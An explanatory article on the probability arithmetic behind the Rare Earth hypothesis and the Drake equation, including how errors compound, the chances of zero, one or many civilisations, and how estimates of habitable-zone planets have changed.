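# Multiplying small probabilities: the argument that a planet like Earth is a rare accident, and its limits

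## What is the argument that a planet like Earth is a rare accident?

The Rare Earth hypothesis is that microbes may be common in the universe but complex life (animals and anything more elaborate) is very scarce. The palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee, both of the University of Washington, proposed it in their 2000 book *Rare Earth: Why Complex Life Is Uncommon in the Universe*. They argue that complex life needs a planet that meets many conditions at once. Each condition rules out some planets, and several rule out most of them. Very few planets meet them all, so even a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars may contain only a handful of planets with animals, or only one.

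Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion planets, and complex life needs five features, each found on one planet in a hundred. If having one feature doesn't change a planet's chance of having the others, one planet in ten billion has all five, and the galaxy holds about ten such planets. If complex life also needs a sixth feature that is equally rare, the expected number falls to 0.1.

Ward and Brownlee's own list is longer and less tidy. The university's announcement of the book, which SpaceNews carried, included these conditions:

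- an orbit at the right distance from the star for water to stay liquid
- enough mass to hold an atmosphere and an ocean
- plate tectonics, the slow movement and recycling of a planet's crust, which works as a thermostat and builds land
- a neighbour the size of Jupiter, whose gravity keeps down the number of comet and asteroid impacts
- a stable orbit that giant planets do not disturb
- a large moon that steadies the planet's tilt, and so its seasons
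- enough carbon for life, but not so much that the greenhouse effect runs away

A planet's position in the Galaxy matters too. Stars near the edge have too few heavy elements to form planets, and violent events near the centre would hinder complex life. Astronomy's *Rare Earth hypothesis* (2022), an article based on interviews with both men, adds a global magnetic field and the arrival of oxygen in the right amount at the right time.

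The conditions also have to last. In *Are We Alone in the Universe?*, a conversation with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson for the television series NOVA, Ward gave Mars as the typical case. He said it probably had water and plate tectonics early on and stayed habitable for perhaps 100 million years. Microbes can make use of a period that short, but animals on Earth took billions of years to appear. Brownlee told The Seattle Times that Earth met all the conditions for so long through "random chance and luck" (*UW experts squelch hope of finding folks on that final frontier*, 2000).

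### The probabilities behind the argument

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). A fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. For planets, a probability is often easier to understand as a fraction of stars. If the probability that a star has a giant planet is 0.1, about one star in ten has one.

A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that other events have happened. For example, a passer-by is more likely to have an umbrella when it is raining than on a random day. The probability of B given A is written P(B | A). Two events are independent if learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other, as with a coin landing heads and rain falling on the same afternoon.

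The chain rule gives the probability that several events all happen. It is the first event's probability times each later event's probability given all the earlier ones:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chance of drawing two aces in a row from a pack of cards, for example, is 4/52 × 3/51, or 1 in 221, because after the first ace only three remain among 51 cards. The chain rule holds for any events. When the events are independent, P(B | A) equals P(B) and P(C | A and B) equals P(C), so the rule reduces to P(A) × P(B) × P(C). Putting the first card back and shuffling makes the two draws independent, and the chance of two aces becomes 4/52 × 4/52, or 1 in 169. Anyone who multiplies the separate probabilities of a planet's conditions in this way has therefore assumed that the conditions are independent.

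Ward made such a calculation in a conversation for NOVA. About three-fifths of the Galaxy's stars are small and dim, and a planet warm enough for life would have to orbit one so closely that the same side always faced the star. Large stars burn out too soon. Double stars probably disturb their planets' orbits. Perhaps half of all stars lie in the dangerous centre of the Galaxy. Ward concluded that "maybe 10 percent" of stars remain. By the chain rule, each cut should be a fraction of the stars left after the earlier cuts, so the figure for the centre should be the share of suitable single stars that lie there. Ward's half is a share of all stars, and using it is valid only if the centre has the same mix of small, large and double stars as the rest of the Galaxy.

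The last concept is the expected number of successes, N, which is the number of sites times the probability of success at each. Six hundred rolls of a die give 100 sixes on average. N is an average, so it can be a fraction, and an N of 1 does not guarantee a success. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, give the chance of at least one success among n sites, each with probability p, as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For many sites and a small p, this is nearly 1 − e⁻ᴺ, where e is about 2.718. When N is 1, the chance is 63 percent. When N is far below 1, the chance is roughly N itself. The formula assumes that the sites are independent of one another, which is a separate assumption from the independence of the conditions on a single planet.

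### The Drake equation

The best-known product of this kind is four decades older than the Rare Earth hypothesis. In 1960 the radio astronomer Frank Drake listened for signals from two nearby stars, and in November 1961 about a dozen scientists met at Green Bank, West Virginia, to discuss whether such searches were worth making. As the SETI Institute's *SETI 101* recounts, Drake wrote the equation to organise the meeting's discussion (SETI stands for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence):

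N = R∗ × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals are detectable now. The last column lists the guesses usually given in histories of the meeting.

| Factor | Meaning | Guess in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| R∗ | Suitable stars that form in the Galaxy each year | 1 |
| fp | Fraction of those stars with planets | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| ne | Planets suitable for life, per star with planets | 1 to 5 |
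| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life appears | 1 |
| fi | Fraction of life-bearing planets on which intelligence appears | 1 |
| fc | Fraction of civilisations that produce detectable signals | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation goes on producing them | 1,000 to 100 million |

Multiplying the lowest guesses gives 20 civilisations, and multiplying the highest gives 50 million. Only the first factor was based on much evidence at the time. Drake came to favour 10,000 civilisations, and the astronomer Carl Sagan a million.

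Drake compared his equation to counting the students at a university by multiplying the number of freshmen who arrive each year by the number of years a student stays. The first six factors give the number of new signalling civilisations per year, and L is the number of years each one remains detectable. Baak and Snoek also describe a version that starts from the number of stars in the Galaxy and replaces L with the fraction of the Galaxy's history for which a civilisation is detectable. The two versions agree if stars have formed at a steady rate. If that rate is R∗ and stars have formed for T years, there have been R∗ × T stars, and R∗ × L equals that number times L/T. The second version makes it easy to see that Drake's N is an expected number, a count of sites multiplied by a string of fractions.

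Most of Drake's fractions are conditional by definition. The factor fi, for instance, applies only to planets that already have life. The equation therefore follows the chain rule, and the conditions do not have to be independent as long as each estimate covers only the planets that passed the earlier stages.

### The Rare Earth equation

Ward and Brownlee answered with an equation that counts planets with animals instead of civilisations. Ward explained the change in NOVA's *How Rare Is the Earth?*: they wanted to "up the ante" by asking what percentage of planets have worms. If even worms are improbable, civilisations must be more so. The equation is:

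N = N∗ × fp × fpm × ne × ng × fi × fc × fl × fm × fj × fme

| Factor | Meaning | Likely size on the Rare Earth view |
|---|---|---|
| N∗ | Stars in the Galaxy | 100 to 500 billion |
| fp | Fraction of stars with planets | Unclear in 2000 |
| fpm | Fraction of planets that are rocky and rich in metals | Unclear in 2000 |
| ne | Average number of planets in a star's habitable zone, where water stays liquid | At most about 1 |
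| ng | Fraction of stars in the habitable part of the Galaxy | About 0.1 |
| fi | Fraction of habitable planets where microbes arise | Probably large |
| fc | Fraction of planets with microbes where animals arise | Perhaps very small |
| fl | Fraction of a planet's lifetime during which it has animals | 0.1 to 0.2 for Earth |
| fm | Fraction of planets with a large moon | Small |
| fj | Fraction of planetary systems with a Jupiter-sized planet | Possibly large |
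| fme | Fraction of planets with few enough mass extinctions | Possibly small |

The figure for fl follows from Brownlee's remark to Astronomy that Earth will have an atmosphere fit for animals for only 10 or 20 percent of its lifespan. Three of the symbols have different meanings in Drake's equation, where fl stands for the appearance of life, fi for the appearance of intelligence and fc for the production of signals.

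Baak and Snoek count five more fractions in the Rare Earth estimate than in Drake's (fpm, ng, fm, fj and fme in the table), and these narrow habitable planets down to Earth-like ones. Teaching notes from the University of Maryland describe the same step as splitting Drake's fl, the chance that life appears, into pieces such as the chance of a large moon. Several of the added fractions are shares of all planets or all planetary systems, rather than of those that have met the other conditions, so multiplying them gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent.

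Ward and Brownlee never worked out N. "We always stayed away from that," Ward told NOVA. They wanted to point out the conditions, not to produce a number. In *Intelligent Life in Our Galaxy?* (2021), the physicist John Cramer, their university colleague, credits them with the essential arguments but notes that they put no value on the probability of complex life.

We can still work backwards to the value that their claim requires. If the Galaxy has 500 billion stars with an average of one planet each in the habitable zone, and the nine remaining fractions multiply to one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰), it has about 50 planets with animals. If they multiply to one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the expected number is 0.5. The hypothesis therefore requires a product of about 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Nine equal fractions of about 1 in 13 would give this product, but Ward and Brownlee expect some of the nine to be large,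 so others have to be much smaller than 1 in 13. The figure of one in ten billion is a numerical interpretation of the word "rare" and is not based on measurements of the nine fractions. For several of them, Earth is the only known example.

### Rare, very rare and unique

The multiplication can support three different conclusions, and writers often run them together.

The weakest version of the argument is that any given planet is unlikely to have complex life. This claim is only about p, the probability for a single planet, so it could be true even if the galaxy had many planets with complex life. If p were one in a million, for example, 500 billion planets would still include about half a million with complex life.

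Whether successes are rare in the Galaxy depends on N, and so on both the number of sites and the odds at each. It also depends on what counts as rare. Ward told Tyson that even a hundred civilisations among 500 billion stars would be "pretty rare", and he gave The Seattle Times a range of one to 100 for the Galaxy.

It takes much more to conclude that Earth is the only success. If p is the same at every site and the sites are independent, the chance that no planet other than Earth succeeded is about e⁻ᴺ. That is about 2 in 10²² for N = 50 and 61 percent for N = 0.5. So even when the product is as low as one in a trillion, there is about a 40 percent chance that animals live somewhere else in the Galaxy.

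The answer also depends on the region considered. Baak and Snoek use 3 × 10¹¹ stars for the Galaxy and 2 × 10²² for the observable universe, almost 70 billion times as many. If the fractions are the same everywhere, an expected 0.5 planets with animals in the Galaxy means more than 30 billion in the observable universe. For Earth to probably be unique in the observable universe, the nine fractions would have to multiply to about 10⁻²³, a hundred billion times smaller than one in a trillion.

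Ward himself distinguishes between these claims. He told Tyson that he could not believe ours was the only intelligence in the universe, though there might be only one per galaxy: "we're not alone; we're lonely." Summaries of his view are less careful. The introduction to his other interview with NOVA says he believes that "we are effectively alone in the universe", but in the interview itself he calls intelligence elsewhere so probable that he could not see betting against it. *Numerical Testing of The Rare Earth Hypothesis using Monte Carlo Realisation Techniques* (2010) calls intelligent life rare and then, in the same sentence, "perhaps unique to the planet Earth".

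### What people use the argument for

The argument is mainly used to answer the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where are they?" The Galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars. If even a small share of them had produced civilisations, one might expect some sign by now, such as a signal or a visit, but astronomers have found none. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a review of the proposed solutions, treats "Rare Earth" hypotheses as a separate class. Under these hypotheses, we have found no sign because there are not many civilisations to notice. A few could still exist, but so far apart that, as Ward put it to Tyson, "you could never signal back and forth".

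The silence fits other explanations equally well. Animals might be common and technology rare, which would make the Rare Earth equation's N large and Drake's N small. Or civilisations might arise often but not last. Cramer discusses a computer simulation of the Galaxy by Xiang Cai, Jonathan Jiang and colleagues in which the peak number of civilisations ranged from 25 to about 7.8 million, depending on the assumptions. One assumption was the probability that a civilisation destroys itself, and Cramer suggests that a high value could explain the silence. Ward also cites the lack of signals as a reason to think that civilisations are few. That is a fair inference, but someone who lowers N because of the silence cannot then count the silence as further evidence for the low N.

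If the argument is right, N in Drake's equation is small and a radio search for other civilizations is unlikely to succeed. Ward told NOVA that he does not expect SETI to find a signal, although he sees no reason to stop looking. Brownlee predicts that any life astronomers find elsewhere is likely to be microbial, which telescopes could eventually test. Drake rejected Ward and Brownlee's premise, telling The Seattle Times that they underestimated how well life adapts to extreme conditions. If he is right, some items on their list are features of Earth but not requirements for life.

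Some advocates of intelligent design have taken the long list of conditions as evidence that somebody arranged them. Ward and Brownlee attribute the combination to chance. When their book appeared, Danny Faulkner, a creationist astronomer, told the newspaper that they were "arguing for a remote possibility", while creationists were arguing for a probability of zero. The outcome depends on how many planets there are only if the probability is above zero, since otherwise no number of planets would produce a success.

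## How fast does the product shrink, and how much do small errors matter?

Suppose a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and a star must meet ten conditions before complex life can appear on one of its planets. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the conditions are independent and that we know the probability of each, though real estimates are uncertain. If each probability is 0.1, their product is one in ten billion, and the expected number of stars that meet all ten conditions, N, is 10. If each is 0.05, N is about 0.01. If each is 0.2, N is about 10,000.

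Someone who guesses that a typical condition holds for one star in five would conclude that the galaxy has thousands of planets with complex life, while someone who guesses one in twenty, which sounds just as moderate, would conclude that it almost certainly has none.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Logarithms show where the difference comes from. The logarithm of a number (to base 10) is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3 and the logarithm of 0.1 is −1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

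log N = log(number of stars) + log f₁ + log f₂ + … + log f₁₀

In base-10 logarithms, the 100 billion stars contribute 11 and each factor of 0.1 contributes −1. Ten such factors leave 11 − 10 = 1, so N = 10. An eleventh would reduce N to 1, and a twelfth to 0.1. If the ten factors were each 0.05 instead, each would contribute about −1.3, leaving about −2, or N ≈ 0.01. If they were each 0.2, each would contribute about −0.7, leaving about 4, or N ≈ 10,000.

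Halving a factor subtracts 0.3 from the sum. If any one factor alone is wrong by a factor of two, so is N. If all ten are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, N is wrong by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Even ten estimates that are each only 26 percent too high make N about ten times too high.

An error in one factor multiplies N by the ratio of the estimate to the true value, so the same absolute error has a larger effect when the factor is small. Writing 0.51 instead of 0.50 raises N by 2 percent, but writing 0.02 instead of 0.01 doubles it. Because no probability can exceed 1, an estimate of 0.8 can be too low by a factor of at most 1.25, but it could be too high by a factor of a thousand.

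The thousandfold error occurs only if all the mistakes are in the same direction. If five factors are twice their true value and five are half, the errors cancel exactly. If a coin toss decided the direction of each error, then about two times in three the errors would either cancel or leave N wrong by only a factor of four. Ten errors in the same direction are likely only if they have a common cause, such as an estimator who is slightly too pessimistic about every factor.

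Disagreeing about the number of conditions can matter even more than disagreeing about their probabilities. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, considers conditions that each have a probability of 1/2. Ten of them give a product of 1 in 1,024, and a hundred give about 10⁻³⁰. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every condition they both list and still differ by 27 orders of magnitude because one list is longer. Among 100 billion stars, about 100 million would be expected to meet ten such conditions, and fewer than one would be expected to meet 37.

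### The chances of none, one and many

If each of n independent sites has a small probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1 − e⁻ᴺ, where N = np. This is because each site fails with probability 1 − p, which is almost exactly e⁻ᵖ when p is small, so the chance that all n sites fail is about e⁻ᴺ.

For exactly one success, a particular site must succeed while the other n − 1 fail, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n sites could be the successful one, so the total is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For many sites and a small p, this becomes:

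chance of exactly one success = N × e⁻ᴺ

The table applies both formulas to the galaxy with ten equal factors.

| Each factor | N | No success | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0.005% |
| 0.063 | 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.079 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 99.95% |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |

The chance of exactly one success is greatest when the product, N, is 1, and even then it is only 1/e, or about 37 percent. Lowering N makes zero successes more likely, and raising it makes several more likely.

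Adding planets raises the chance of at least one success most when N is small. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) point out in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that this chance is then proportional to the number of attempts, so twice as many planets give twice the chance. Once N is well above 1, at least one success is nearly certain, and more planets only raise the number of successes.

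These formulas are two cases of the Poisson distribution, which describes how many rare, independent events occur. It also applies to civilisations that appear and die out. *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters* (2011) proves that, if civilisations arise at a steady average rate, the number alive at any time tends towards a Poisson distribution whose mean is Drake's N. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (Kipping 2021) derives the same result for civilisations with a constant risk of collapse and confirms it with simulations of a million time steps. The number alive typically differs from N by about the square root of N, so if N is 10,000, the difference is about 100 civilisations, or 1 percent. When N is large, chance therefore has little effect on the count, whereas a twofold error in every factor changes N a thousandfold.

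The chance that we are alone depends on how we account for the one civilisation we know exists, our own. Kipping discards every case with no civilisations. If N is the expected number of civilisations, the chance that at least one more exists is then 1 − N/(eᴺ − 1), which passes one half when N reaches 1.26. Baak and Snoek use an equivalent formula and get 42 percent for N = 1. Another approach treats Earth as one particular site that succeeded. This changes nothing at the other sites, so the chance that another civilisation exists is 1 − e⁻ᴺ, or 63 percent for N = 1. The results differ because "some planet succeeded" is weaker information than "this planet succeeded". The right choice depends on how our own existence counts as evidence, but the two answers never differ by more than a factor of two.

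### Do intermediate numbers need fine-tuning?

In the ten-factor example, N rises from 0.1 to 10 as each factor rises from 0.063 to 0.1. The galaxy probably has no successes below that range and many above it. If the common value of the factors were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it would fall in this range less than 4 percent of the time.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) makes a related argument about civilisations, starting from a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Someone pours an unknown chemical into a long row of beakers of water. We would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. If it dissolved in about half, tiny differences in temperature or pressure across the room would have to determine the result, which would be a strange coincidence. Kipping and Lewis suggest that life should likewise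 arise on nearly all Earth-like planets or on hardly any.

They then build a simple model. The universe has a fixed number of "seats", such as planets, that a civilisation could occupy. Civilisations appear in empty seats at one rate and die out in occupied seats at another. When the births and deaths balance, the fraction of seats occupied is

F = λ / (1 + λ)

where λ is the birth rate per empty seat divided by the death rate per occupied seat. If λ is 1, civilisations occupy half the seats. If λ is 15, they occupy 94 percent, and if it is one in a million, they occupy about one seat in a million. A graph of F against the logarithm of λ is S-shaped, with long flat stretches near 0 and 1 and a short, steep rise between them. We don't know even the order of magnitude of λ. If every order of magnitude is equally plausible, F is probably close to 0 or close to 1.

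Kipping and Lewis reject a value of λ near 1 because searches have found no convincing sign of other technology and Earth had no technological species for almost all of its history. Someone who expects a search to succeed must therefore believe that λ is no greater than about 1 but well above one divided by the number of stars searched. For a survey of 10,000 stars, this leaves a range of about four orders of magnitude. Kipping and Lewis see no sensible lower limit on λ. If it were 10⁻³⁰, a search of all 100 billion stars in the Galaxy would have only a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of finding anything. In Quanta Magazine's *Will We Ever Find Alien Civilizations?* (2026), Kipping compares the optimists' position to living on a "knife edge", where the next ten years of searching happen to be enough.

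The argument is weaker against a modest number of civilisations than it first appears, because a galaxy with nearly all its seats empty can still hold many civilisations. In one of Kipping and Lewis's own examples, λ is 10⁻¹⁰, which gives about ten civilisations among 100 billion stars. Any λ from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻² gives between one and a billion civilisations in such a galaxy. That range spans nine orders of magnitude and is narrow only in comparison with the unlimited range of smaller values below it.

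Lacki had already criticised this use of an unlimited range, in response to a similar argument by the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark reasoned that the observable universe contains other intelligent life if the probability of intelligence per planet is above about 10⁻²¹. But for all we know, the probability could be 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, so we are alone across most of the possible orders of magnitude. Lacki asked where the range should end. If it ends at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance of other intelligent life is 21 percent. Lacki also considered a limit based on the number of possible configurations of the observable universe, which would allow exponents down to about −10¹²². The chance would then be so small that no evidence could persuade us that aliens exist, since a hoax or a hallucination would always be a likelier explanation. The same objection applies to Kipping and Lewis, because their pessimism depends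 on how far down the range extends, and we have no observations that show where it ends.

A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024), an account of the paper for general readers, raises a different problem, that the fraction of successes depends on which planets we count. If we define "Earth-like" strictly enough, nearly every Earth-like planet will have life. Kipping and Lewis partly avoid this problem by letting a seat be a fixed volume of space. But volumes of space vary far more than beakers of the same water, which makes the comparison with Jaynes's experiment less convincing. Kipping and Lewis reply that there is no particular reason to expect even very varied conditions to fall on both sides of an unknown threshold.

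The model also assumes that births and deaths have had time to balance. A civilisation now spreading through the Galaxy would break this assumption. Kipping and Lewis note that even slow probes should fill the Galaxy in less than a billion years, so we would have to be living during a fairly brief transition, which would be another coincidence. They do not extend their pessimism to simple life, because a universe full of microbes fits the observations as well as one with almost none.

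### How small must the product be for us to be alone?

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, calculated how small the probability of a technological species must be for humanity to be the only one in history. They asked how many such species have ever existed, rather than how many exist now, so they could drop the lifetime L from the Drake equation. They then combined the remaining factors into two groups:

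A = (number of planets in habitable zones) × (probability that such a planet ever produces a technological species)

Here A is the expected number of technological species over the region's whole history. The first group of factors comes from planet surveys. Frank and Sullivan took 2 × 10²² stars for the observable universe, assumed that nearly all of them have planets, and used an average of 0.2 habitable-zone planets per star, which gives 4 × 10²¹ habitable-zone planets. The second group combines the chances of life, intelligence and technology, and nobody knows these chances.

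To find the probability per planet at which we are almost certainly alone, they set A, the expected number of technological species, to 0.01. If history ran 100 times, a technological species would appear in only about one run. Dividing 0.01 by the 4 × 10²¹ habitable-zone planets gives 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ per planet, which they call the "pessimism line". Their thresholds for an expected number of 1 are a hundred times higher.

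| Region | Habitable-zone planets | Probability per planet for A = 1 | Probability per planet for A = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Observable universe | 4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻²² | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |

If the true probability is just above the pessimism line of 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ per planet, the expected number is just over 0.01, so the chance that any other technological species has existed is only about 1 percent. Frank and Sullivan's claim that a probability above the line assures us that we are not the only case is therefore too strong. Treating Earth as one particular successful site, a 95 percent chance of another requires an expected number of about 3, and so a probability of 7.5 × 10⁻²² per planet, 300 times the pessimism line. When the probability is a product of ten factors, however, raising each factor by 77 percent is enough to increase the product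 300-fold.

### Many planets against a small product

Soon afterwards, Adam Frank wrote in The New York Times that doubting the past existence of other civilisations "borders on the irrational", because the line is so low. The astrophysicist Ethan Siegel replied in a rebuttal on Big Think that the uncertainties about the origin of life, its evolution and long-term habitability are large enough that we could still be the only spacefaring species ever to exist. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Were There Aliens Before Us?* (2016), Frank withdrew the word "irrational" and agreed that the true value could lie below the line. He still thought that the burden of proof falls on the pessimists, since civilisations have had a chance to arise on some 10 billion trillion planets.

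The number of planets cannot settle the matter, because the expected number also depends on the probability per planet, which a count of planets doesn't measure. The observable universe has about 10^21.6 habitable-zone planets, so the expected number is below 1 whenever that probability is below about 10^−21.6. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, note that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet could be arbitrarily small without contradicting anything we know. Some published estimates of that chance are far below one divided by the number of stars in the observable universe.

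How pessimistic a value such as 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ seems depends on how many factors are multiplied to get it. With three equal factors, each would have to be about one in 74 million, which seems absurdly pessimistic. With ten, each would be about one in 230, and with 79, about one half. A pessimist can therefore reach such a value without believing that any single step is nearly impossible, but has to show that the long list of conditions is real.

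A small product is just as inconclusive without the number of planets. Frank supposes a one-in-a-million chance for each of life, intelligence and technology. The product is 10⁻¹⁸, but 4 × 10²¹ planets would still produce about 4,000 technological species. (Frank gets 10,000 because he rounds the number of planets up to 10²².) He makes the same point about the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 argument, which used ten very unlikely evolutionary steps to reach a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Carter thought this was more than enough to make us unique in the visible universe. With Frank and Sullivan's count of planets, the expected number is about 40.

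Even smaller probabilities matter if one success can spread. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-copying machines that travel between galaxies and prevent new observers from arising in the regions they reach. At a tenth of the speed of light, these machines would have filled more than 99.9 percent of the universe by now if about one star in 10¹⁶ had ever launched them. Among 2 × 10²² stars, that fraction amounts to two million launches. The sites in this model are not independent, because a single launch can prevent later successes across many galaxies.

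## How common, and how necessary, are the conditions on the list?

A condition makes complex life rarer only if complex life needs it and few planets meet it. Animals may need carbon, but carbon is so widespread that requiring it rules out few planets. Rings like Saturn's are unusual, but nobody thinks animals need them.

Many conditions might help complex life without being essential. Suppose a fraction f of planets meets a condition, and planets that fail it produce complex life r times as often as planets that meet it. The condition then multiplies the expected number of successes, N, by

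f + (1 − f) × r

The multiplier ranges from f, when complex life is impossible without the condition (r = 0, as in the Rare Earth equation), to 1, when the condition makes no difference (r = 1). If one planet in a hundred has a large moon and the moon is essential, the multiplier is 0.01. If planets without a large moon develop complex life a tenth as often as planets with one, the multiplier is about 0.11, and someone who treats the moon as essential will get an N about one-eleventh of the correct value.

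### A rocky planet in the habitable zone

When Ward and Brownlee wrote *Rare Earth*, astronomers knew of few planets outside the Solar System. Ward and Brownlee argued that only 5 or 6 percent of stars had planets, and that most of those planets were giants orbiting very close to their stars (Ramirez, 2020, *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'*). Such giants were the easiest planets to find. Astronomers now believe that nearly all stars have planets.

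James Kasting, whose climate models underlie the usual definition of the habitable zone (the orbits where water can stay liquid), reviewed the book soon after it appeared. He liked it but thought much of its evidence could equally support the view that complex life is common. For example, he objected to calling the habitable zone narrow when a planetary system had about an even chance of having a planet in that zone.

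NASA designed the Kepler space telescope to measure eta-Earth, the average number of rocky planets in the habitable zone of a Sun-like star. From 2009 to 2013, Kepler monitored more than 150,000 stars for transits, the slight dimming when a planet passes in front of its star. *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main results, including those for 2015, 2017 and 2021 in the table. The other rows come from *The Occurrence Rate of Earth Analog Planets Orbiting Sunlike Stars* (2011), *Accounting for Multiplicity in Calculating Eta Earth* (Zink and Hansen, 2019) and *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (Bergsten, Ciardi and colleagues, 2026).

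| Year | Planets per 100 Sun-like stars | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.1 to 2.8 | Early Kepler data |
| 2015 | 77 | Kepler team's preliminary result |
| 2017 | About 60 | NASA study group's combined value |
| 2019 | Up to 34 | Model that allows for several planets per star |
| 2021 | 37 to 60 (58 to 88 for a wider zone) | Kepler team's final result |
| 2026 | 10 to 12 (16 to 19 for a wider zone) | Model that corrects for hidden companion stars |

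The estimates have not converged, mainly because planets like Earth lie at the limit of what Kepler could detect, as Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*. The Kepler team required three transits to count a planet, and the telescope watched the same stars for 1,420 days, so it could not detect a planet with a year longer than 710 days. The habitable zone of a Sun-like star extends beyond that. The telescope's electronics also produced false signals that recurred about every 372 days, close to the length of Earth's year. Most Sun-like stars flickered more than the Sun does, which made small planets harder to detect. NASA approved four more years of observation to compensate, but in 2013 a second of the telescope's four reaction wheels failed and it could no longer point steadily.

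Kepler found just one Earth-sized planet in the habitable zone of a star closely resembling the Sun. Astronomers therefore estimate how common such planets are by extrapolating from larger planets and from planets on shorter orbits. According to Fernandes and colleagues, adding or removing a single candidate planet can change the estimate by a factor of two or three. Lowering the minimum size from 0.75 to 0.5 times Earth's radius more than doubled one estimate. Some of the small planets close to their stars are probably the cores of larger planets that lost their atmospheres, and such cores would be rare in the habitable zone. Leaving out the small planets on the shortest orbits reduced another estimate by a factor of four to eight.

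Other corrections raise the figure. Bergsten and colleagues took sharp images of 198 of Kepler's stars and found that 20 percent had a companion star that Kepler could not separate from them. The companion's light makes a transit look shallower, so Kepler missed more small planets than astronomers had assumed. Correcting for this raises eta-Earth by roughly 20 to 45 percent, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

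A planet in the zone is not necessarily habitable, and *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation* (2026) notes that astronomers have not yet identified a true twin of Earth around a Sun-like star. Parts of the zone may also be unsuitable for animals. A planet near the outer edge would need a thick carbon dioxide atmosphere to stay warm, and animals like Earth's could not breathe it. Ramirez calculates that a zone for complex life would be half as wide, ending at 1.31 times Earth's distance from the Sun instead of 1.67. He suggests that 5 to 10 percent of stars have a rocky planet in this narrower zone.

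These disagreements matter to anyone designing a telescope to look for such planets, but much less to the Rare Earth hypothesis. The highest estimate in the table is 80 times the lowest, but for the hypothesis to hold, the probabilities must multiply to about one in ten billion. Even if only one star in a hundred has a rocky planet in its habitable zone, a galaxy of 500 billion stars has five billion such stars.

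### A favourable place in the Galaxy

Ward and Brownlee estimate that one star in ten lies in the habitable part of the Galaxy. Their figure reflects the shortage of heavy elements far from the centre and the danger near it from supernovae, exploding stars whose radiation could damage life. There is some direct evidence for the first effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that planets slightly larger than Earth are much less common around stars with under about 40 percent of the Sun's proportion of iron.

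Models that combine the two effects disagree about which region is best. In *The Galactic Habitable Zone Around M and FGK Stars* (2017), the number of stars with habitable planets peaks about 26,000 light-years from the centre, the Sun's distance. The simulation in *Grandeur in this view of life* (2016) puts the best conditions about twice as far out. In that simulation, among stars of roughly the Sun's age that had spent at least 90 percent of their lives in favourable conditions, fewer than 1 percent were at the Sun's distance. *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) describes work that favours the centre, despite its supernovae.

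These results depend on where and in what numbers stars formed, and on how much harm each modeller assumes a nearby supernova does. A planet may recover from a mass extinction, so a bad location may make complex life less likely without ruling it out. Even if Ward and Brownlee's figure of one in ten is correct, this factor reduces the number of suitable planets only tenfold. The remaining planets may also have had plenty of time for complex life to develop. *Fermi's Paradox* cites a calculation that Earth-like planets in the Galaxy have a median age of 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion more than Earth's.

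### A large moon

The Moon steadies the tilt of Earth's axis, which varies only between 22.1 and 24.5 degrees over a cycle of about 41,000 years. According to Ramirez, the tilt wandered between 0 and about 85 degrees in early simulations of an Earth without the Moon. More complex models have since reduced the range to about 50 degrees. He thinks that even this smaller range would cause temperature changes catastrophic for complex life, and that Ward and Brownlee's argument probably still holds.

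Ramirez considers two ways a moonless planet might avoid the problem. A dense carbon dioxide atmosphere would spread heat around the planet, but animals probably couldn't breathe it. Slower rotation would also make the climate milder, and Earth might have rotated more slowly without the giant impact that formed the Moon. But that impact may have brought much of Earth's water, so without it the planet might have been dry.

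The simulations show what would happen to Earth without the Moon, but the Rare Earth equation requires the fraction of rocky planets whose climate stays tolerable for any reason, including planets with different neighbours and rotation. The danger from a wandering tilt also depends on the organism. Ward and Brownlee set their threshold at animals as simple as worms, and some worms live on the deep sea floor, where the temperature barely changes with the seasons. A wandering tilt is a greater threat to animals on land.

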